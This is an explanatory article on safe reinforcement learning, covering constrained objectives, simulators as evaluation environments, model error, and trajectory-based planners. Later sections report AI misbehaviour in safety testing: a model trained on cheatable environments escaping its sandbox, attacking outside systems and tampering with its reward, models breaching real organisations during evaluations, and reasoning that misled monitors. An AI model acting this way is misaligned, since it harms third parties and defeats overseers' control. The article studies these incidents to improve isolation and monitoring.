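# Choosing safe trajectories in a separate evaluation environment: reinforcement learning and the role of prior knowledge

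## What a separate evaluation environment is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If the program controls a machine near people, it can do harm while it is still learning. In one family of methods, the program tries out behaviour in a simulator or a model learned from data, and only behaviour that looks safe there is used on the real machine.

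### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the program that picks actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. It can specify a single action or give each action a probability.

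Following a policy for a time produces a trajectory, the sequence $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to key concepts in reinforcement learning, treats "trajectory" and "rollout" as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish a rollout, which is one run of a policy, from the trajectory that run produces. The return $R(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

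Chance usually enters both the policy and the environment, so one policy can produce many trajectories. The probability of any particular one, over $T$ steps, is

$$P(\tau \mid \pi) = \rho_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \pi(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability that the environment moves to $s_{t+1}$ after action $a_t$. The agent's goal is the policy with the highest expected return, $J_r(\pi)$, which is the average of $R(\tau)$ over all these trajectories. The whole arrangement is a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

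Suppose a warehouse robot carries boxes from a loading dock to a packing station. Its state includes its position, speed and load, and where people are standing. Its actions are to speed up, brake and turn. It receives a higher reward for faster deliveries. It can take a short cut through an aisle where people pick goods off the shelves, or a longer route around the perimeter. At the start it has no information about either route, so it has to explore by taking actions that do not look best at the moment, to learn what they lead to.

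Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the usual rules for exploring make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. Epsilon-greedy picks an action at random every so often, and R-max treats every untried action as promising. The worst result in a video game is a lost score, but in the warehouse an agent following either rule could try moving at full speed towards a person.

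### Cost and budget

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the robot does something dangerous steers it to the safer route only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery earns 10 points by the short cut and 7 by the perimeter, and that the robot comes within a metre of a person 0.2 times per trip on the short cut and 0.02 times per trip on the perimeter. With a penalty of 10 points per near miss, the short cut still scores higher, by 8 to 6.8. With a penalty of 20, the perimeter scores higher, by 6.6 to 6. The two routes score equally at a penalty of about 16.7, but the designer can calculate that figure only after measuring both routes, which was the purpose of exploring.

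Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make this objection in general form: nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the safety level they want. They add that a fixed penalty, even a correct one, does nothing to keep the agent safe while it is still learning. Their alternative is to record harm separately. A cost $c(s,a)$ measures harm at each step (here, 1 for a near miss and 0 otherwise), and a budget $d$ limits its expected total. The problem becomes

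$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total cost, computed in the same way as the expected return. This is a constrained Markov decision process. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains the change with a self-driving car: the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine for a collision until the car meets it.

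A budget on an expected total still allows a robot to take an over-budget route some of the time. If $d$ is 0.05 near misses per trip, the short cut is over budget and the perimeter is under it. But a robot that picks the short cut at random on one trip in six averages exactly 0.05 near misses per trip and earns 7.5 points per trip, half a point more than the perimeter alone. This is the optimal policy among all mixtures of the two routes, so a manager who wants the robot to keep out of that aisle needs a different constraint.

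*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to write the safety constraint. Some limit an average, as here. Others limit the chance of ever entering an unsafe state, or require the limit to hold at every step with probability 1. The stricter forms usually give more safety and less reward. Limiting an average can also limit a probability, because the chance of at least one near miss on a trip cannot exceed the expected number of near misses. An undiscounted budget of 0.05 therefore also caps the share of trips with any near miss at 5%.

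None of these forms catches a harm that the cost leaves out. If nobody assigned a cost to blocking a fire exit, a robot can park in front of one without recording a safety violation. For this reason, critics of the constrained approach argue that it only moves the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing a good cost. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach a cost function by example, as they can a reward function. They also conjecture that a rule such as "do not strike a human" carries over from task to task better than a reward does.

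### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning policies that maximise return where it matters to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The distinction between learning and deployment matters because learning a safe policy can itself be dangerous. Suppose the robot makes 2,000 learning trips with 0.3 near misses on each, then settles on the perimeter route at 0.02. The final policy is well within the budget, but the robot had 600 near misses while learning it. Ray and colleagues therefore measure the average cost over the whole of training as well as the return and cost of the final policy.

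*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) writes the stronger requirement as $J_c(\pi_n, f) \le d$ for every episode $n$, where $\pi_n$ is the policy the agent uses in that episode and $f$ describes how the real environment responds. The agent may collect too little reward while it learns, but it must stay within the budget $d$ in every episode.

Many popular algorithms come with no such assurance. Lagrangian methods, the common choice, adjust the penalty automatically during training. According to *ProSh* (2025), they move towards a safe policy but do not guarantee safety either during training or in the final policy. Wachi and colleagues note that offline methods are safe during training by construction, because they learn from a fixed set of records without interacting with the environment. Training in a simulator is also harmless because it does not touch the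 real environment, but this does not guarantee that the trained policy will be safe outside the simulator.

### The procedure in four steps

The target environment is where the agent must finally act and where harm counts. For the robot, this is the real warehouse. The evaluation environment is a separate simulator, learned model or isolated copy where the agent's behaviour is tested and judged first. For the robot, this is a simulated copy of the warehouse with the same shelves, a physical model of the robot and scripted people who walk around.

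A similar phrase has a different meaning in reinforcement learning software. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the guide to the widely used library Stable-Baselines3, recommends a "separate test environment" because the random actions an agent takes to explore distort its scores during training. This environment is for measuring how well the agent does its task, usually over 5 to 20 episodes, rather than for preventing harm in the real world.

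Researchers were rehearsing in models for the sake of safety before the practice had its current names. The survey by García and Fernández describes methods from 2010 that learn a model from a teacher's demonstrations and then use it to work out a policy offline, and therefore safely. By 2016 training robots in simulators was already common, and that year Amodei and colleagues listed "simulated exploration" among six routes to safe exploration. They argued that the more an agent explores in simulation, the fewer chances it has to cause a catastrophe. They added that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly. They suggested learning about danger in simulation and then exploring more conservatively in reality.

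They also explained why a simpler safeguard is not enough. A designer can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, or fit a warehouse robot with an emergency brake. These safeguards work when only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows all of them in advance. An agent that runs a power grid can fail in too many ways to list.

Methods differ a good deal in detail, but most follow the same sequence.

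1. **Sample trajectories.** Run each candidate policy many times in the evaluation environment. The simulated robot makes 1,000 trips by the short cut and 1,000 by the perimeter.
2. **Score them for harm.** Add up the cost along each trajectory and take the average. If the short cut produces 200 near misses and the perimeter 20, the estimates of $J_c$ are 0.2 and 0.02.
3. **Select the safe ones, or train on them.** The simplest rule drops every candidate whose estimate is over budget and keeps the best earner among the rest. Alternatively, a learning algorithm changes the policy over many rounds of simulated trips until its cost falls below the budget.
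4. **Act in the target environment.** The robot drives the real route, often with a fallback policy in reserve: a cautious policy that takes over when the current one looks too risky. Records of the real trips can then go back into the simulator to correct it.

Wendl and colleagues describe a recent example and cite the 2016 paper for its simulated step. The agent may try dangerous behaviour freely inside a learned model, but a simulated run ends when the fallback policy would have stepped in on the real machine. The agent therefore learns to look for behaviour that earns more reward than the fallback without triggering it.

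Step 3 passes a policy or a plan to step 4 rather than a trajectory, because real people will not step into the aisle at the same moments as the scripted ones. In the formula for $P(\tau \mid \pi)$, the policy term $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the same in the simulator and the warehouse, but the transition term $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ differs. Step 2 therefore estimates the cost under the simulator's transitions, and extra rollouts do not correct for the difference. If the simulated floor has too much grip, a million trips give a very precise estimate of the near misses on that floor, but the estimate may still be wrong for the real one.

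This difference in how the two environments respond to the same action is the sim-to-real gap, and *SPiDR* (2025) warns that it can make policies trained in simulation violate real-world constraints. Ray and colleagues expected that good simulators would be so hard to build for very complex systems, or for those involving people, that training would shift to the real world. However, *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) still starts from the observation that training directly on real systems is expensive and often unsafe, which remains a reason to use simulators.

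### What the simulator already contains

Building the simulated warehouse required a floor plan, the robot's braking distance and some idea of how people walk when they are looking at shelves. These are all prior domain knowledge, which is anything about the domain that is available before learning starts: a simulator, a model, data, a safe policy, a cost function or known limits. Even a little of it can be very useful. Amodei and colleagues ask whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers, a question that takes almost no knowledge of tigers to answer. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that with such knowledge an agent can avoid catastrophic actions that it would otherwise have to experience to learn that they are catastrophic.

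Wendl and colleagues express prior knowledge as a set, $\mathcal{F}_0$, of all the models of the environment that are still plausible before the first real trial. When the knowledge comes from a simulator $\mu_0$ whose error is at most $u$, the set is

$$\mathcal{F}_0 = \{\tilde f : |\tilde f - \mu_0| \le u\}.$$

If the simulated robot stops from full speed in 1.2 metres, and its engineers trust that figure to within 0.3 metres, the true distance is between 0.9 and 1.5 metres. A cautious policy has to be safe even if the distance is 1.5 metres. The less the engineers know, the wider this range and the slower the cautious policy. With no bound on the error, any braking distance is plausible, and the engineers could not call any speed above zero safe.

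The zero-knowledge method is at that far end, starting with no simulator, model, data or safe policy for the domain. It may still receive a cost signal, but it learns a state's cost only by entering that state. García and Fernández conclude that such a learner cannot completely avoid harm in high-risk environments.

The more usual term for "zero-knowledge" learning is "tabula rasa", which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains as learning with no prior knowledge of the environment or task. "Zero-knowledge" is not a standard label here, and it is unrelated to zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography. "Zero-shot" also has a different meaning. *SPiDR* uses it to describe a policy that must be safe on first contact with the real system, after plenty of training in a simulator. Some authors use "zero-knowledge" loosely. For example, *MiniZero* (2023) applies "zero-knowledge learning"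 to AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without records of expert games. AlphaZero does not meet the tabula rasa definition, because it had the rules, and the rules of a board game amount to a perfect simulator.

The same ambiguity affects claims about safety. Suppose one robot rehearses in the simulated warehouse and then has three near misses in its first month on the real floor, while another, which started from scratch, has three hundred. The first robot may have the better learning algorithm, or the algorithms may be equally good and the difference may come entirely from the floor plan, braking distance and scripted people that engineers supplied beforehand. If the simulator is itself domain knowledge, outperforming a method without one does not by itself show that the learning algorithm is better.

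## Building the evaluation environment

Engineers can write a simulator by hand, train a model on records of the target environment, or build a controlled copy of the target in hardware or software. These options differ in what the engineers must know beforehand, where the cost numbers come from, and how easily a run can restart from a chosen state.

### Three kinds of evaluation environment

A hand-written simulator consists of equations of motion and adjustable parameters, such as the robot's mass and the friction of the floor. Engineers must know the domain well enough to specify these. Harm labels are easy to produce because the program stores the position of every object, so one line of code can label a state harmful whenever the robot comes within a metre of a person. Engineers can also restore any state by setting the variables, and start a thousand runs from the moment someone steps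 into the aisle. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) note in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a simulator is also often easier to access than the real environment.

Engineers can estimate unknown simulator parameters by fitting them to real data. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that search for the mass and friction values that make simulated trajectories match real ones. This requires some real driving, and it corrects only errors in parameters that the simulator's equations already include. If the simulator uses one friction value for the whole floor, no single value will match both the dry aisles and the wet patch by the loading dock.

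A learned model replaces the equations with a function, usually a neural network, that engineers fit to records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Many such models predict the change in state rather than the new state, so that $\hat{s}_{t+1} = s_t + f_\theta(s_t, a_t)$, where $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network. Fitting the function requires no physics equations, but somebody has to drive the real robot to collect the records. The cost can come from the same one-metre rule, applied to predicted positions, or from a second function trained on recorded harms. The second function cannot predict a kind of harm that is absent from the records.

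A run in a learned model can start from any state, but the model's predictions may be worthless in states far from its training data. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that a model's accuracy depends on which states its training data covers, and these may not include the states that matter for the task. Collecting data on dangerous states risks damage or injury. Their records from a real quadrotor, a four-rotor aircraft weighing 27 grams, consist mostly of flights that ended in loss of control or a collision with a wall. These flights did little damage because the aircraft was so light, but nobody would collect such data with a loaded warehouse robot among people.

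A controlled copy, such as a test track, a test hall or an isolated computer, needs the least theory, because a real concrete floor, for example, has the right friction even if nobody has measured it. Engineers do need to know which features of the target matter and how to isolate the copy. Harm labels come from sensors and observers, or from logs of what a software agent read, changed and sent. A software copy is easy to restore from a saved snapshot, but this does not undo anything the agent did outside the copy. In a test hall, someone has to carry the robot back, and nobody can restart a run with the robot already at full speed. The robot can also cause real harm there, such as by hitting a technician.

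### Testing fidelity

To test a simulator or a learned model, engineers set aside records of the target environment that they did not use to build it. The quickest test compares each predicted next state with the recorded one:

$$\epsilon_t = \|\hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1}\|.$$

The average of $\epsilon_t$ is the one-step prediction error. It can be small even when the model is useless for judging safety, partly because an average gives every step the same weight. Suppose 200 of 10,000 recorded steps involve hard braking. A model that is wrong by 0.5 cm on ordinary steps and by 25.5 cm on braking steps has an average error of only 1 cm.

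Errors also accumulate. Estimating a policy's cost takes whole trajectories, and a one-step model produces them by using each prediction as the input for the next. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest one-step error and $e_h$ the error after $h$ steps. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the model, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Each step stretches the old error and adds a new one, so $e_{h+1} \le L e_h + \epsilon$. Starting from zero error, after $H$ steps

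$$e_H \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \ne 1).$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With a one-step error of 1 cm, the limit after 50 steps is about 10 cm if $L = 0.9$, 50 cm if $L = 1$, and 11.6 metres if $L = 1.1$. The one-step test gives the same result in all three cases.

These are upper limits, and actual errors may be much smaller. Lambert and colleagues measured the actual errors on a simulated system whose stability they could adjust. When the system was stable, the error soon levelled off. As the system approached instability, predictions got worse quickly, and once it was unstable, the error grew too fast to plot. Adding noise or more state variables made predictions less accurate but hardly changed how fast the errors compounded. A drone or a balancing robot therefore needs more careful testing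 over long horizons than a cart that rolls to a stop when its motor cuts out. Even where the error levelled off, the predictions had usually already become useless for control.

The second test therefore covers whole trajectories. Engineers start the model from a recorded state, apply the recorded actions and compare the predicted states with the recorded ones after each step. *Live in the Moment* (2022) reports the error at each step over 20 rollouts of a simulated one-legged robot. These per-step errors are more useful than a single average because they show how far ahead the model can predict.

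Engineers can then keep rollouts within that horizon, or train the model differently. *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) trains the model to minimize a weighted sum of its errors at several horizons. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) instead predicts the outcome of a whole sequence of actions directly, so no prediction becomes the input for another. Short rollouts are simpler, but a robot that looks only two seconds ahead cannot discover that the far end of an aisle is blocked.

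A low trajectory error can also be misleading. On the simple system that Lambert and colleagues studied, a rule that predicted zero at every step had errors comparable to a neural network's, although it would be useless for control. They found that the ranking of model types varied between systems, and they advise testing several types on each new application.

The third test compares predicted with observed cost, the quantity used to decide which policies pass. Engineers run the same policy in both environments and compare the average cost per trip. Individual trips will differ, but the near-miss rates should agree over many trips. This test requires real trips, and many of them when harm is rare. If 5% of trips really involve a near miss, the robot still has about an 8% chance of completing 50 trips without one. Engineers may also have to use a cautious policy for safety, in which case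 they learn little about the short cut.

### How learners exploit simulator errors

A model can pass all three tests and still give misleading results when an algorithm trains in it. The tests use trajectories from earlier policies, but the algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest simulated return, which may score well only because the simulator is wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem model exploitation and notes that it can get worse the more an agent plans inside a flawed model. Suppose the simulated floor has too much grip at one corner. If the earlier policies all took that corner slowly, the tests won't reveal the error. Training then produces a policy that takes the corner at full speed, which makes the real robot slide into the shelves.

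Simply choosing the best of many candidates has a similar effect. Suppose 100 routes would all earn 7 points per trip in reality, and simulator errors shift each estimate at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The route with the highest estimate will score about 9.5 on average in the simulator but still earn 7 in reality. Likewise, the route with the lowest simulated cost probably has a cost that the simulator underestimates.

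When an algorithm exploits errors in the simulator, the simulated return is usually high and the real return poor. An ordinary sim-to-real gap can have the same effect, so the trend during training is more informative. If the simulated return keeps rising while the real return of the same policies stalls or falls, the algorithm is probably exploiting errors. Engineers can check for this without risk by scoring policies in a second simulator, built separately and never used for training. They can also train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning.

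In software environments the corresponding problem is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, reports that the company paused changes to its training environments in April 2026 and flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. The company also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward function. It did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. Errors in a training environment can therefore affect an agent's behaviour well beyond the task where they occur.

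### Adding an intermediate stage

Engineers can reduce the risk of moving from a simulator to the target environment by adding another environment between them. Hsu and colleagues call their three stages Sim, Lab and Real. They modelled the Lab on test tracks for self-driving cars and on the test warehouse of the robot maker Boston Dynamics. The task was to steer a camera-equipped, four-legged robot through furnished rooms to a goal without hitting anything.

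In Sim, the robot trained in 500 simulated rooms with randomly arranged furniture and random camera tilts. Collisions did not matter there, so it could freely learn two policies, one for reaching the goal and a backup for avoiding obstacles. The harm signal was the distance to the nearest obstacle at every step rather than a mark for each collision, which let the backup policy learn from near misses.

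On their project page, Hsu and colleagues describe the Lab as more realistic and more safety-critical than Sim. The Lab had 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts. The backup policy took over whenever the other policy proposed an action that seemed likely to bring the robot too close to an obstacle.

In the Real environment, the team ran the robot three times in each of ten places in a Princeton University building. It reached the goal in 23 of the 30 runs, hit something in 4 and did neither in 3. In new simulated rooms of the Lab type, 79% of runs were free of collisions, compared with 87% in reality, a difference that chance could easily explain with only 30 real runs. The method and two competitors also ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality. These results suggest that the Lab was a fair guide to real performance, but the robot still collides too often to be used in a home with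 children.

The team also tested what each stage contributed in simpler simulated rooms. Removing Sim increased safety violations during Lab training by 11% to 65%, depending on the setting. Removing the Lab increased the share of unsuccessful runs at the end by 8% to 16%.

The Lab in these experiments was a simulator. The method needs at least a few hundred Lab environments to give a tight statistical guarantee, more than a university team could physically build. The results therefore support training in varied simulated rooms before realistic ones, but they do not show how safe the robot would be while learning in a physical Lab. The guarantee assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms.

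### When the separation fails

A simulated warehouse cannot hurt anyone because nothing in it physically moves. Software agents, such as language models that run commands, are harder to isolate. Their evaluation environment is often a real computer, and its separation from the internet depends on settings that someone can get wrong.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of Anthropic's models. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, which added a fourth incident.

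The two accounts differ on the cause. In July the company regarded the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which the models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had also discounted evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. In one case, researchers re-ran a model from points within the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

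These incidents complicate the idea that a policy is the same in both environments. If a language model is told that it is in a simulation, that statement is part of its input, so the test measures how the model behaves when told this. Anthropic encountered this problem when it recreated one of the incidents in an actual simulation. The model from the original incident took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The company is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world.

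Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check isolation before every evaluation. One barrier is not enough. In a separate case in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved, since agents given an impossible task are more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area. Instructions should say "do not access the internet" rather than "you have no internet access", because the first still applies if the isolation fails.

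Partners should also monitor each run as it happens and stop it if the agent leaves the permitted area. The monitor should check network activity as well as the agent's written reasoning. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after a run, the monitors missed one incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. The equivalent precaution in a robot test hall is to check before each session that the hall is empty and the robot has no link to the live warehouse.

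### Objections to sandbox training

Some critics doubt that training in an isolated environment, or sandbox, is enough even when the isolation holds. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, raises three objections. Because of the sim-to-real gap, behaviour that works in the sandbox may do serious harm outside it. A deployed system should also keep learning, which means trying some actions that turn out badly. Finally, its designers have less control over what it learns from after deployment, as when Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned racist language from its users. Barrington proposes adding absolute prohibitions on certain extremely harmful acts, however valuable their results might be.

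A sandbox need not be the only protection, and designers can use it more than once. The robot that Hsu and colleagues built, for example, kept its backup policy running in the real rooms. If a system has to keep learning, its designers can collect records under the current policy, check them, retrain in the evaluation environment and release the new policy only after it passes the same tests. This answers much of the objection about exploration and the one about uncontrolled data. However, it slows learning, and a cautious policy may never visit the states it would learn most from.

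The objection about the sim-to-real gap is harder to answer. A backup policy trained in a simulator can inherit the simulator's errors, and the robot's four collisions happened while its backup policy was on. Prohibitions have a similar weakness, however. Barrington accepts that designers must define them precisely enough to leave no loopholes. His formal version also rounds very small expected harms down to zero, since otherwise even driving to the supermarket would be forbidden. An agent must therefore estimate how likely an act is to kill someone, and if it cannot safely try the act, it needs a model to make the estimate. If that model overestimates the floor's grip, a rule against hitting people will let the robot brake just as late as a cost budget would.

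## Sampling trajectories and choosing the safe ones

Once the evaluation environment works, designers must decide what to run in it, how to score each trajectory for harm, and how to use the scores. They must also decide how many runs to make, because a route with no crashes in 100 simulated trips may still average one crash in every 50.

### What to sample and how to score it

The smallest unit to sample is an action sequence, such as "brake for half a second, then turn left". This suits an agent that plans as it goes, because it needs only the next action and can plan again a moment later. But the sequence is fixed, so if a simulated person steps into the aisle, the robot carries on with the listed actions. Rollouts of a policy include its reactions to such events. Designers can also choose among recorded trajectories instead of generating new rollouts, and then use the chosen ones as training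 data.

The usual scores can rank the same candidates differently. Suppose the robot makes ten simulated trips on each of two routes. On route A, two trips have one near miss each. On route B, only one trip has near misses, but it has three. Route B has fewer trips with a near miss, but route A has fewer near misses per trip on average (0.2 against 0.3) and fewer in its worst trip (one against three).

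Counting trips with any violation suits harms that end the trip, such as a crash. The average suits a limit on total cost. The single worst trip depends heavily on luck, so designers who care about bad cases more often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share of trips. For the worst fifth, CVaR is 1 on route A and 1.5 on route B.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) applies the discard rule described earlier to action sequences, rejecting those whose predicted total cost is over a threshold. If every sequence is over the threshold, none is left to choose. Ranking the sequences by cost avoids this problem, although even the lowest-cost sequence may be unsafe.

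### Planning with a learned model

An early method shows the ranking rule at work. Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Safe Shooting*, built an agent that starts without a model of its system. It acts at random for one episode and fits a neural network to the recorded transitions. From then on it plans with the network, and refits it after every episode. Engineers supply the reward and cost functions. At each step, the simplest of the three planners works as follows:

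1. Draw 100 random sequences of ten actions.
2. Run each sequence once in the learned model, starting from the current state, and add up its predicted reward and cost.
3. Keep the sequences with the lowest cost, and pick the one with the highest reward among them.
4. Perform only its first action, observe the new state and start again.

Cost comes first in this ranking, so no amount of reward can make up for a higher predicted cost. The other two planners sample small neural-network policies instead of action sequences. They keep the collection varied by sorting policies into cells based on the states each policy visits. Safe MAP-Elites keeps the lowest-cost policy in each cell and creates new policies only from those with zero predicted cost.

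The team tested the planners on two simulated devices, which stood in for the real system. A pendulum had to swing upright without passing through angles between 20 and 30 degrees. An acrobot, a pendulum with two links, earned more reward the higher its tip rose, but the top quarter of its range was unsafe. Paolo and colleagues measured the share of time steps that each method spent in the unsafe zone:

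| Method | Pendulum, unsafe steps | Acrobot, unsafe steps | Acrobot, mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting, ignoring cost | 1.49% | 24.8% | 2.07 |
| Safe Random Shooting | 0.35% | 1.1% | 1.35 |
| Safe MAP-Elites | 0.63% | 1.1% | 1.64 |
| Lagrangian method without a model | 2.05% | 3.7% | 0.94 |

The acrobot result is clear, but the pendulum differences are within the margins of error. Planning also reduced trial and error on the acrobot, where Safe Random Shooting needed about 1,600 steps to reach a set reward level and the Lagrangian method needed about 24,000. Even so, a 1.1% rate of unsafe steps means about two in a 200-step episode. The planner runs each sequence once in a model that predicts a single outcome, so it can predict zero cost without estimating how likely a violation is.

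More recent planners use the same cycle on much harder problems. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to simulated city driving. Ten times a second, its planner scores 135 action sequences, each 1.6 seconds long. It then draws new sequences close to the 16 best, scores those, and performs the first action of a weighted average of the best. The planner does not score this average, which can be worse than the best candidate. For example, averaging swerving left with swerving right gives a plan to drive straight ahead.

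A plan's score is its predicted return minus a penalty for risk. The penalty is 50 times the predicted probability that a collision has already happened, averaged over the plan's steps. A certain collision at the start lowers the score by 50 points, about the whole return of a good plan, and one halfway through lowers it by about 25. Unlike the ranking in *Guided Safe Shooting*, this rule lets a high enough reward outweigh a small risk.

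A risk predictor trained on driving records can learn that braking leads to collisions, because drivers brake hard when they are in danger. Qu and colleagues corrected this by penalising the predictor during training whenever adding more braking to a plan raised its predicted risk.

They tested the planner on 76 routes, three times each. Adding the risk penalty reduced collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km and raised the share of routes completed without a collision from 38% to 50%. Collisions with vehicles fell only from 31.7 to 28.3 per 100 km, which could be due to chance. The penalty clearly helps, but the remaining rate of pedestrian collisions is far from safe, even for dense simulated traffic.

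### Training on sorted trajectories

A planner has to search again at every step. Designers can instead use the scored trajectories to train a policy. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, sorted trajectories by their return $R(\tau)$ and total cost $C(\tau)$:

$$\text{good: } R(\tau) \ge R_G \text{ and } C(\tau) \le c_{\max}; \qquad \text{bad: } R(\tau) < R_B \text{ or } C(\tau) > c_{\max}.$$

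Here $c_{\max}$ is the cost limit, and $R_G$ and $R_B$ are reward thresholds. A trajectory within the limit whose reward lies between the two thresholds belongs to neither group. In each round, the current policy produces new trajectories and the algorithm sorts them. A classifier learns to tell bad trajectories from a mixture of good ones and ones from the current policy, and its output is the training signal that moves the policy away from bad behaviour.

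Hoang and colleagues tested the method on six Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a block while avoiding hazards. They set the cost limit at 18 but trained the starting policy with a limit of 28, so it would produce more high-reward trajectories to learn from. Their method earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit on all six tasks. Using only the good or only the bad trajectories gave worse results.

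A CVaR version of the method adds about 0.8 standard deviations to a trajectory's cost before comparing it with the limit. If the limit is 18 and costs have a standard deviation of 5, a trajectory must have a cost of 14 or less to count as good. This version earned more reward than an earlier CVaR method at the same expected cost.

Sorting trajectories one at a time can make a lucky policy look safe. Suppose the warehouse robot's records hold 1,000 trips by the short cut and 1,000 by the perimeter, with at most one near miss per trip. At the rates used earlier, 800 of the short-cut trips and 980 of the perimeter trips have no near miss. On those 800 short-cut trips, people happened to stay out of the robot's way. A policy that copies the clean trips in proportion takes the short cut 45% of the time and averages 0.10 near misses per trip, twice the budget of 0.05, although its training data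 contain none.

Repeating the process helps because each new policy takes the short cut a little less often. If the robot copies only clean trips, it needs eight rounds to get within the budget. Learning from bad trips too should speed this up, since 200 of the 220 bad trips used the short cut. In experiments by Hoang and colleagues, simply copying good trajectories earned the most reward but broke the cost limit in both tasks where they tried it.

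Their proof that sorting improves a policy assumes that some policy can avoid the bad trajectories entirely and keep the others in the same proportions, but they acknowledge that such a policy may not exist. The method also needs good trajectories to begin with. When they started from six random policies on one task, one run failed to reach a high reward until they let the reward threshold adjust to what the policy could achieve. The method fails if the cost limit is so strict that almost no trajectory meets it.

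The policy also has to produce many bad trajectories during training, which is acceptable only in a simulator. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) avoids this by sorting a fixed dataset. It treats every trajectory over the cost threshold as undesirable and, among the rest, favors those with more reward.

### Learning what is unsafe from whole-trajectory labels

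Most of these methods need somebody to define a cost for every step. A supervisor may find it easier to watch a whole trajectory and judge whether it was safe. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) trained a model on one such safety label per trajectory, without giving it the cost function or the budget. It is difficult to work out which of perhaps 1,000 steps made a trajectory unsafe.

Their method, TraCeS, estimates the probability that a trajectory is safe as a product of one factor per step:

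$$\hat P(\text{safe} \mid \tau) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat P_t^{\Delta}, \qquad 0 \le \hat P_t^{\Delta} \le 1.$$

Each factor is the estimated probability after a step divided by the estimate before that step. Suppose the estimate is 0.98 until the robot takes a corner at full speed, and 0.49 afterwards. That step has a factor of 0.5, while a step that leaves the estimate unchanged has a factor of 1. Factors never exceed 1, because later good behaviour cannot undo an earlier harm.

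Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so $-\log \hat P_t^{\Delta}$ can serve as the cost of a step in an ordinary constrained algorithm. The cost is 0.69 for the corner and 0 for the uneventful step. Low and Kumar wanted at least 90% of trajectories to be safe, so they set the budget at $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105.

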